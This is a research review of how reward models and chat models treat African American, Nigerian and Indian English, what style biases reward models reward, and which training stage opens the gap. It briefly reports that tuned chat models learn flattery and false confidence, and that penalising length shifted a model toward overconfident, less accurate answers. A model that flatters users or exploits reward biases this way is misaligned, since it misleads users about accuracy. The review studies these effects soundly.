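A similar tendency appears in language models that are not reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all gave higher probability to standard continuations, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Results were mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations of African American English text. Phi-4 chose the standard one 60% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose the African American English one 63% of the time.

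A model that doesn't mirror a user's dialect is not clearly serving them badly. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A tenant writing to a landlord may also want a letter in formal English. The experiment shows which dialect the training would encourage the model to write in, but not whether the model would understand the request.

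### How much dialect the training data contains

Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy loss may come partly from a shortage of African American English in preference data. They found public training data for 13 of the 17 reward models and ran the dialect classifier on a sample of up to 30,000 examples from each dataset. The average score for African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08 for every model's data.

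The same classifier gave 0.39 to the human-written African American English and 0.19 to its standard equivalents. Since even standard text can score well above zero, these scores are not percentages of text in the dialect. The comparison still supports the claim that the dialect is rare in the data. It also raises a doubt about the translated benchmark, because translation increased the prompts' average score only from 0.12 to 0.15. By this measure, the translated prompts are much closer to the originals than to tweets from dialect speakers.

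The data cannot show whether the shortage caused the accuracy loss, because all 13 models have about the same shortage. The model with the highest dialect score, 0.08, lost one point of accuracy. Of the models that scored 0.07, one lost two points and another lost seven.

### What else could explain the accuracy loss

The main problem is that Mire and colleagues translated prompts and answers together, so a loss of accuracy could come from the dialect in the prompt or the dialect in the answers. Their examples suggest that the answers are at least sometimes the cause. They list eight cases in which a model chose correctly before translation and wrongly afterwards, and in four of these the translation rules had left the prompt unchanged. One such prompt was "Divide 45 by 9". The correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5.", and the reward model gave a higher score to the wrong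 answer, "22.5".

That example suggests that accuracy can fall even when the reward model does not misread the prompt. The rules can change more in a long answer than in a short one, and they cannot change an answer such as "22.5" at all. In four of the eight cases, the worse answer was a bare number or a one-line refusal. If reward models give lower scores for altered spelling and grammar, a long correct answer will lose more points than a short bad one. The eight cases are illustrations, not a random sample, so they do not show how often this happens.

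The rules may also be at fault. They turned "How do I kill a person" into "Ha do I kill a person", and "euthanize" into "ufenize". Few people would write this way in any dialect, and reward models might score these spellings as they would typing errors.

The researchers also assumed that the original labels still apply after translation. If people would reverse their preference for a fraction *f* of the translated pairs, then a reward model that agrees with people at rate *a* in both dialects would have a measured accuracy of

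$$(1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a) = a - f\,(2a-1)$$

The average accuracy on the original text was about 78%, so reversed preferences on 7% of the pairs would produce the whole 4-point loss even if the models were equally good in both dialects. Mire and colleagues looked at some of the translations and thought the labels were still correct. Asking dialect speakers to judge the translated pairs would show whether they were right.

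### How much any rewording costs

A loss of 4 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy falls when the wording changes but the dialect does not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison by changing RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday variation, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest target code, arithmetic or safety questions. The table gives accuracy before and after six of these changes for three of the ten reward models tested.

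| Change to prompt and answers | Skywork 8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% |
| A wrong letter in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% | 83% → 64% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Repeated translation to Spanish and back | 90% → 75% | 88% → 74% | 83% → 70% |
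| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |

InternLM2-20B also appears in the dialect study, where it lost 4 points, compared with 8 on paraphrases and about 10 on text with wrong letters. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different parts of RewardBench and change different amounts of the text. A paraphrase can also alter the meaning slightly or improve the worse answer. Still, the comparison shows that changes unrelated to dialect can lower these models' scores by well over 4 points.

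The dialect loss could therefore come from a general sensitivity to unfamiliar wording rather than a specific bias against African American English. If so, learners of English and people who type carelessly would have the same problem. The loss would still be harmful, because dialect speakers' wording differs from the standard in every conversation, not just when they make a typing error.

The losses also vary a good deal between models. One of the ten, QRM, rose from 75% accuracy to about 80% with several kinds of typing error. The classifier model that was most accurate on the original text lost its lead on 18 of the 28 changes.

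### A test that changes only the prompt

To test whether dialect prompts distort training, a researcher could write each request in two dialects and keep the answers the same. Translating the answers too, independently of the prompts, gives four combinations of prompt and answer dialect.

| | Standard answers | African American English answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard prompt** | Ordinary accuracy | Effect of the answers' dialect |
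| **African American English prompt** | Effect of the prompt's dialect | Both effects together |

Mire and colleagues compare accuracy when the prompt and answers are both standard with accuracy when both are translated. The prompt-only test keeps the answers standard and translates only the prompt. The researchers already scored this combination for their mirroring experiment, but they report average scores, not how often the better answer scored higher.

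The cancellation argument shows what to measure. For a standard prompt *x*, its dialect version *x̃*, a better answer *y_w* and a worse one *y_l*, the relevant quantity is the change in the better answer's lead:

$$\Delta = \big[r(\tilde{x},y_w)-r(\tilde{x},y_l)\big]-\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]$$

If the scores of the better and worse answers fall from 3 and 1 to 0 and −2, Δ is zero because the gap between them is still 2. If they go from 3 and 1 to 1 and 2, Δ is −3 and the worse answer now scores higher.

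In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) came close to this design by giving ten reward models the same correct answer after the standard version of a question and after its African American English version. The scores shifted, in different directions on different tasks. Because each question had only one answer, the experiment couldn't show whether the shift would change how a model ranks answers or would affect them all equally and cancel out when they are compared.

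Zhou and Li (2026) offer a better template in *RMGAP*, although they studied paraphrases rather than dialect. They wrote three versions of each prompt and had reward models rank the same four answers under each. A model counts as consistent on an item only if all three rankings are identical. A dialect test doesn't need to be this strict, because swapping the two worst answers would count as a failure even if the best answer stayed first. Recording the top-ranked answer and the size of its lead would be more informative.

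The effect of rewording a prompt also depends on which answers are being compared. Some of the changes in *reWordBench* affect only the prompt, and one makes it almost unreadable by moving every letter two places along the alphabet. With this change, Skywork 8B still chose the better answer 60% of the time and InternLM2-20B 65% of the time, down from 91% and 92%. A third model fell to 19%, far below chance. So changing the prompt alone can change the ranking, but a reward model can also get many RewardBench items right when the prompt is scrambled this badly. A model that mildly misread dialect could still get such items right.

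A sensitive test needs pairs of answers in which the better one depends on what the prompt means. Zhou and Li wrote a separate prompt for each of their four answers, so the best answer to one prompt is wrong for the others. The same method would work with dialect grammar. For example, "My landlord be keeping people deposits" describes a habit. One answer might explain how to report a landlord who does this to many tenants, and another how to settle a single dispute. A reward model that treats "be" as an error for "is" could rank the answer about a single dispute higher.

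As controls, the test would also need a Standard American English paraphrase of each prompt and a version with typing errors, each with about as many words changed as in the dialect version. If all three versions reverse the ranking equally often, the problem is unfamiliar wording in general. Speakers of African American English should write the dialect prompts, confirm that they ask for the same thing as the originals, and judge the answers.

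Reporting only accuracy would hide some of the effect. A 4-point loss could mean that 4% of the rankings changed, all for the worse, or that 12% got worse and 8% got better. Changes in both directions also affect how many items a study needs. If dialect wording changed the winner on 10% of items and reduced accuracy by 2 points, a researcher would need about 2,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. Mire and colleagues had slightly fewer, and people would have to write all of the prompts.

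If dialect prompts reversed more rankings than the controls, the next step would be to train the same reward model with and without additional dialect prompts. Each version would need several training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that repeated runs of one training setup ranked 15% to 19% of answer pairs in opposite orders, which could easily hide an effect of a few percentage points.

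### Training reward models to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They used a dataset in which people had given each answer *y* a score *s*, and had a language model write a paraphrase *ỹ* of each answer. They then trained the reward model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2\Big]$$

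The first term rewards agreement with the human score, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The researchers set α, the weight of the penalty, to 10.

| Part of RewardBench | Original wording: ordinary → paraphrase training | Changed wording: ordinary → paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
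| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Rewording chat items lowered accuracy by 15.3 points with ordinary training and by 7.9 points with paraphrase training. Only 4.3 points of that 7.4-point difference came from higher accuracy on the reworded items. The other 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the original items. On safety items, paraphrase training lowered accuracy on both the original and the reworded versions, and the gap between them narrowed only because accuracy fell further on the originals.

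The penalty also reduced the loss on all changes to chat items other than paraphrases, including typing errors, from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the same scores as the originals, helped less than the penalty did.

The reward model trained on paraphrases also picked somewhat better answers. Wu and colleagues had a chat model write 64 answers to each prompt and used each reward model to pick one. A language model acting as judge favored the paraphrase-trained model's pick over the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases. When the researchers compared only answers of almost equal length, to rule out a preference for longer ones, the figure was between 52% and 58%, depending on the setting. The judge and the model that wrote the paraphrases were both versions of Llama 3, so human judges would be a useful check.

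A different remedy may avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary wording. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on answers that a language model had deliberately made better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. They also took pairs of answers, matched them with unrelated questions, and labelled them as ties. Their reward model was more robust than the alternatives on *reWordBench*, and its average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%.

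Neither method teaches a reward model that two wordings of a request mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers, because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early tests. They do not explain why, but one possibility is that their penalty, applied to prompts, would force the model to give each answer the same score under both wordings. Preference tuning does not require this, since a score difference that is the same for every answer does no harm. A penalty on Δ² would apply only to changes in an answer's lead over another. A developer who also filters data by absolute score would still need the stricter penalty, which requires equal scores.

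## The answer style that reward models favour

If a reward model gives a bonus for long answers or bulleted lists, preference tuning will push a chat model towards that style, no matter who is asking. Tuning compares answers to the same prompt, and one answer can have the feature while another lacks it. A deduction that applies equally to every answer to a dialect prompt cancels out in that comparison.

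### How a feature earns a bonus

Preference data records which answer people chose but not why. Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question. A reward model can predict many of these choices by scoring longer answers higher, since length is easier to detect than coverage.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined which answer styles people preferred in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

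A reward model with nothing else to go on would match the figure for lists by adding a bonus *b* to every answer that has one:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(b)=0.655 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\log\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64$$

The chat model can end up writing lists far more often than 65.5% of the time. The model that maximises the RLHF objective has the starting model's odds of using the feature multiplied by $e^{b/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. The table assumes the starting model uses the feature in half of its answers, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good.

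| Feature | How often people chose it | Bonus | Share of answers with it, β = 1 | Share of answers with it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 65.5% | 0.64 | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 | 54.4% | 85% |

These values of β are illustrative, and real training does not fully reach the ideal model. But a slight majority preference among annotators can still lead to a style that most answers share.

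### Changing one feature at a time

Features of an answer tend to occur together, so a correlation between length and reward might be due to lists or detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing too eagerly with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that traces of rewriting would appear in both.

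Three people judged each of the 100 pairs made for each feature. Their majority verdict was then compared with the choices of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Like people, the reward models chose the version with a list about nine times in ten, so this strong preference was not a mistake. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, while the chat models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

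### When the better answer is the plainer one

The RM-Bench benchmark tests what happens when style and correctness conflict. The better answer is the more elaborately formatted one in its Easy part and the plainer one in its Hard part. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models, which scored 87% to 93% on Easy and 46% to 52% on Hard. Size helped little. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 92.8% on Easy and 52.4% on Hard.

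In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a similar average on Hard, 52.5%, across five other reward models. They also assembled a test from human votes on a public chat site, using only comparisons in which style favours the answer people rejected. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 51%. Scores below 50% are less surprising on a test where style always misleads, but they still show that several models favour style over substance when the two conflict.

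The direction of the bias can also change between generations of models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score correct and wrong answers to school math problems. The correct answers were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model favored padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, scored padded correct answers too low and more often ranked the wrong answer higher.

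All five reward models also gave lower scores to hedged answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A chat model tuned on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

### Repairing the scores

One way to reduce these biases is to balance the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This taught the reward models that jargon, for example, does not make an answer good. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the models had not been favoring the feature more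 than people did. Developers therefore need human judgments for each feature before suppressing it.

Another approach is to separate the score for style from the score for quality. ODIN trains a reward model to produce one score that tracks length and another that does not, and developers use only the second. Simpler methods estimate how much length adds to the score and subtract that amount afterwards. The table shows how two of these methods affected one of the models that Shinoda and colleagues tested, alongside the results of their own method.

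| Version of the FsfairX reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues' method | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points and lowered it on Easy by 29. The model had favored elaborate answers, with a gap of 39 points between the two parts, and now favored plain ones, with a gap of 20. The overall score barely changed, so it did not reveal this reversal.

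For the method in the last row, Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls most closely with features such as length and bold text, and fixed each at its median value. This avoided the trade-off mostly because it changed so little. Accuracy on Hard fell by 0.8 points in this reward model and rose by 1.9 in a second one.

Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of individual neurons. They average the model's internal state over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction *p* of length one. From each internal state *h* they then subtract the part that lies along it:

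$$h_{\text{new}} = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order. It did not work well for flattery or for a tendency to score answers by how much they resemble a particular language model's writing. Those biases do not seem to lie along a single direction.

Liu and colleagues change only the last step, where the reward model turns its internal state into a score. For each new dataset, they choose which features to correct. Average accuracy on Hard rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On the test built from human votes, the weakest model rose from 20% to 56%.

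### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* why better benchmark scores are not enough. They tuned a small Llama model with a reward model and deducted points in proportion to each answer's length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice scores held steady. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

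Features such as length and confidence correlate with quality and with each other. So when extra length no longer raises the reward, the chat model can still raise it by sounding confident.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because tuning leads the chat model to write answers unlike those in the set. They recommend using the repaired scores to tune at least two chat models, or to select among the models' answers, and then checking the results for length, confidence, flattery and correctness. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had fixed the bias rather than shifted or overcorrected it.

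Liu and colleagues come fairly close to this standard. They used their edited scores to tune two chat models and to select among the models' answers. A separate model judged the resulting answers less wordy and less flattering, at similar quality.

Bias substitution could also affect dialect speakers. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more formal, a developer who penalizes length might strengthen the preference for formal Standard American English without noticing. To find out, the developer would have to measure dialect and formality alongside the other features.

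### Do models write like their annotators?

Some of the favored style might come from annotators' own English. The best-known proposed example is "delve", a word ChatGPT used conspicuously often. In 2024 a *Guardian* columnist attributed this to Nigerian annotators, arguing that the word is more common in Nigerian business English than in Britain or the United States.

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, disputes this with counts from a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top, so "delve" is a poor marker of Nigerian English in particular. The counts do not quite refute the columnist, whose argument required only that Nigerians use the word more than Britons and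 Americans do.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) provides a more direct test. Between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, a large annotation company closed its platform in Nigeria. Chooi measured how closely each model's two-word sequences matched samples of Nigerian and American English, before and after post-training. The two models started about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also came to avoid contractions such as "it's", which fits the formal register that Nigerian schools encourage.

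The evidence that annotators caused this is weak. Chooi infers from Meta's likely use of the company that Nigerians worked on Llama 2, and the two models' post-training differed in other ways. The samples may also differ in genre. The sequences that marked Nigerian English included "of the" and "such as", while "do you" and "I was" marked American English, and the same phrases could separate formal writing from conversation in any country. The tuned Llama 3.1 used "delve" 12 times, and the tuned Llama 2 used it only 7 times in a slightly smaller sample. If Nigerian annotators were the cause, Llama 2 should have used it more.

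Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether annotators prefer the words that language models overuse. They identified words that Llama used much more after post-training, such as "nuanced", and made pairs of scientific abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited readers from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire annotators there. After exclusions for carelessness, readers favored the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of about 4,000 choices. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, this small majority could grow to 72% of answers.

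But Juzek and Ward had no comparison group of American or British readers, who might have chosen the same way. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggested that hurried annotators use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, annotators' working conditions would matter more than their variety of English. The models tested in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* still wrote mostly American forms, so annotators abroad have not displaced American norms.

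Ugwuanyi describes a harm to Nigerians that exists whoever is right about "delve". After the investor Paul Graham said that the word in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and now risked being accused of cheating.

### Who wants which style

None of these studies of reward models compares groups of users, so it is a conjecture that a preference for lists, jargon or confidence gives dialect speakers or less fluent writers worse answers. Such preferences could also help these users. Jargon is probably harder for a learner of English than for a lawyer, but the learner may find a list easier to follow than a paragraph. The human verdicts collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues are little help in settling this, because for four of the five features the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain.

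Researchers have asked dialect speakers about one feature of answer style, the dialect of the answer. Reward models score answers in the standard language higher than answers in dialect, even when the prompt is in dialect. Whether this serves dialect speakers badly depends on whether they want answers in their own dialect.

There is a reasonable case that users would prefer answers in their own language variety. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people trusted professionals more when they shared characteristics such as ethnicity, and in which chatbots built better rapport when they mixed languages as their users did. A model that answers everyone in Standard American English also reinforces the idea that other varieties are improper.

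Finch and colleagues had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve students who regularly use the dialect rated the results. The standard version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role, and ratings fell as the dialect got heavier. The heavy versions respelled words to imitate pronunciation, which may have read as caricature. Eight students also rated spoken conversations, and they preferred an African American voice reading standard wording to a standard voice.

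Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found the same tendency in a much larger sample. They showed 498 speakers of African American English short suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using the dialect and one using standard English. Participants trusted the standard assistant more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions more often, though these differences were small (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations). One participant said the dialect assistant "sounds like a joke and not natural", while another said its answers "felt more like me talking". The 487 speakers of Queer slang showed no clear preference for either assistant.

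Neither experiment tests mirroring in the strict sense. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's turns, so the raters saw it use African American English with a user who did not. Basoah's participants clicked buttons and never wrote to the assistant. People may react differently when a model picks up a dialect they have just used.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave 104 Black Americans seven situations and five options for the model's behaviour, one of which was to detect and match the user's variety of English.

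| Situation | Always standard | Always African American English | Let the user switch | Match automatically | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an email | 72 | 5 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Customer service | 43 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Assistant at work | 35 | 7 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 13 | 35 | 21 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 20 | 32 | 15 | 10 |
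| Completing a text message | 22 | 7 | 34 | 34 | 7 |

Automatic matching was never the sole favorite, and it did best for text messages, where the model would be continuing the user's own writing. Poor imitation may not fully explain this reluctance. In a second part of the study, when the prompt included genuine examples, Black American annotators found dialect text from models about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not consider it mocking.

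Models often do worse with language varieties that have fewer examples to learn from. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) warns that models exaggerate the features of these varieties and so reinforce stereotypes. Ugwuanyi reports one case in which ChatGPT was asked for an academic abstract in Nigerian English and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language.

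Answering in standard language by default, with an easy way to switch, fits these findings better than automatically mirroring the user's dialect. Developers are still responsible for making sure that models understand prompts written in dialect.

When a model mirrors a learner's level of fluency, simpler words and shorter sentences might help, but copying the learner's mistakes would not. These studies covered only dialect and slang, so they leave open whether learners would want simpler answers.

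## Which training stage opens the gap

A model could start to serve some writers worse at any of four points: tokenization, pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning. A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens before the model reads it, and it may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. Pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, supplies most of what the model knows about any dialect. Instruction tuning and preference tuning come afterwards. Each starting point would produce a different pattern of results in tests of the base model (one that has only been pretrained) and its later versions.

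| Suspected source | What tests should find if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Tokenization | The gap shrinks when the model receives all text cut up in the same way |
| Pretraining | The base model already has the gap, on any task it can do |
| Instruction tuning | The gap widens between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, and depends on the tuning data |
| Preference tuning | The gap is small after instruction tuning and widens afterwards |

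Several of these explanations could be partly right. Pretraining could also leave a model with a weakness that appears only after instruction tuning teaches it to attempt the task.

### A guessing game in three Englishes

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran an early stage-by-stage test using transcripts of a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words and the other tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct guess, cut off each transcript just before that guess, and asked the models for the word.

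The base models did about equally badly on all three varieties. Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral 7B about 8%. The table shows how many points Mistral gained from two different rounds of instruction tuning.

| Instruction-tuned version of Mistral | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

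All three groups gained, but the gap between American and Indian English grew from about 1 point to about 15 in Mistral SFT and about 17 in OpenChat.

Preference tuning changed much less. Tuning Mistral SFT into Zephyr raised accuracy significantly on American English. Tuning OpenChat into Starling made no significant difference, although accuracy dropped most on Nigerian English. GPT-4 judged the answers in both cases, so human annotators' difficulty with a dialect could not have directly affected the rankings. Meta has not released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two stages on that model.

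The pattern did not hold for every model Ryan and colleagues tested. The chat version of Yi-6B, which went through instruction tuning only, gained 7.4 points on Indian English, 4.0 on American and 2.4 on Nigerian.

The transcripts are also not translations of one another. In one, an American hints at Steve Jobs by mentioning a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit. In another, Indian players talk about the parts of a motorbike. Some of the gap could therefore come from the subject matter or from how helpful the hints were.

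### Equal scores near zero

The base models' near-equality is weak evidence that they understood the three varieties equally well, because they failed at least nine times in ten on all of them. Suppose that base Mistral already understood American transcripts better, but usually failed for an unrelated reason, such as continuing the conversation instead of naming the word. After tuning, Mistral SFT got roughly 37% right on American English and 22% on Indian English. If the base model had the same ability but made a proper attempt only a fraction *e* of the time, its 8% on American English gives

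$$e \times 0.37 = 0.08 \;\Rightarrow\; e \approx 0.22, \qquad 0.22 \times 0.22 \approx 0.05$$

The base model would then have scored about 5% on Indian English. A 15-point gap in ability would have appeared as a 3-point gap in the scores, and the researchers found a gap of about 1 point. On these assumptions, a hidden gap could explain only part of the growth. It could explain more if the base model solved only the easiest games, because those may be easy in any variety of English.

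Base models sometimes respond poorly to prompts in an unusual form. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary prompts with every word split into single-character tokens. When asked for a recipe, a base model produced text like "I aam glade tio hear". It had partly understood the request, but it seemed to mistake the odd tokens for misspellings and imitate them. Instruction-tuned models given the same input answered fluently.

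The researchers then varied the tuning to find out why it helped. They scored a small Llama model on the share of its words that were among the 10,000 most common in English. The score was 0.79 after ordinary instruction tuning. It fell to 0.07 when they removed the formatting that separates prompt from answer, and to 0.18 when they kept the formatting but replaced each prompt and answer with two parts of a single answer. The benefit remained when they included the prompt in the error calculation.

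So instruction tuning can make a model more tolerant of strange input, even when the tuning data contains none. This suggests that training on tidy prompts does not always harm people who write differently, although the evidence comes from single-character tokens, not dialects. It also means that a base model that answers an unusual prompt poorly may be imitating the prompt rather than misunderstanding it.

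### A few foreign-language examples

Ryan and colleagues compared tuning data with results more directly for other languages. They ran language-identification software on the instruction data used to tune two models, counting user and assistant messages separately.

| Language | Messages in Tülu's data | Messages in Zephyr's data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 (86.9%) | 1,458,969 (99.9%) |
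| Spanish | 33,091 | 876 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 71 | 0 |

Tülu's developers meant to train it on English, but 13.1% of the training messages were in other languages. Tülu improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, and in six of them at a task that required copying the answer from a passage. Zephyr got significantly worse at the copying task in six of the nine languages, but not at reading comprehension.

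Tülu and Zephyr have different base models, so Starling is a better comparison for Zephyr. Starling and Zephyr both started from Mistral, but Starling's instruction data shared several multilingual sources with Tülu's. Starling improved in most languages on the copying task. All the chat models got worse at that task in Bengali, the language with almost no examples.

This suggests that a modest share of varied data can help the people it represents without harming the majority, since Tülu's largest gain in reading comprehension was still in English. But the datasets differ in many ways besides language. The foreign-language messages include answers, so they taught the models to write those languages as well as read them, whereas dialect prompts with standard answers would not teach a model to write the dialect.

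### Testing the tokenizer

*The Dialect Tax* starts from a gap in finished chat models. It tested them on 1,200 problems in coding, logic, math and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. The table shows accuracy when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
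| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

Tokenizers treat the dialects differently. They used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for tweets in African American English than for standard rewrites of the same tweets. But they used fewer tokens for text that software had translated into Indian English than for the standard original. If token counts explained the quality gap, Indian English should have had an advantage in the guessing game, but it did worse than American English.

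For a more direct test, Yang used the method of Zheng and colleagues to split both versions of each problem into single characters, which removes any difference in how the tokenizer splits the words. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The African American English version was still harder for the models to predict in 93% of pairs.

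This is good evidence that the way a prompt is split into tokens when the model answers is not the main cause. The tokenizer may still contribute, because the models were trained on ordinarily tokenized text and any harm done during training would remain. Character tokens also lower accuracy in general, which could enlarge or hide a small gap. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, three instruction-tuned models kept between 62% and 91% of their usual performance when given character tokens.

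### Differences that predate tuning

Yang also measured how well nine base models predicted the text of whole problems, rather than the short sentences used to compare "color" with "colour". The loss per token was about 0.56 higher for African American English, so perplexity was about 75% higher (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). A perplexity filter could therefore discard many dialect prompts before post-training begins.

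The next measurement concerned what a model would learn from each text. The gradient *g(x)* describes how a model's parameters would change the loss on text *x*. A small training step of size η on *x* changes the loss on another text *x′* by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(x') \approx -\,\eta\; g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

The more closely two gradients point in the same direction, the more learning from one text helps with the other. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, pairs of unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Two versions of the same problem, one in standard English and one in African American English, scored only 0.35. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English problem had a similar effect, with a score of 0.36.

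Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. The score is positive, so some learning still carries over from standard problems to their dialect versions. If all the gradients are equally large, a training step on a standard problem helps with its dialect version about 61% as much as with an unrelated standard problem (0.35 ÷ 0.57).

A less worrying explanation for the low score is that the gradient depends heavily on wording, because the loss covers every word of the problem. Unrelated problems in similar formal English share much of their phrasing and layout, while a dialect version changes the grammar and spelling. The gradients could therefore differ even if the model understood both versions perfectly. Gradient similarity was also almost uncorrelated with whether the model answered both versions correctly (−0.01).

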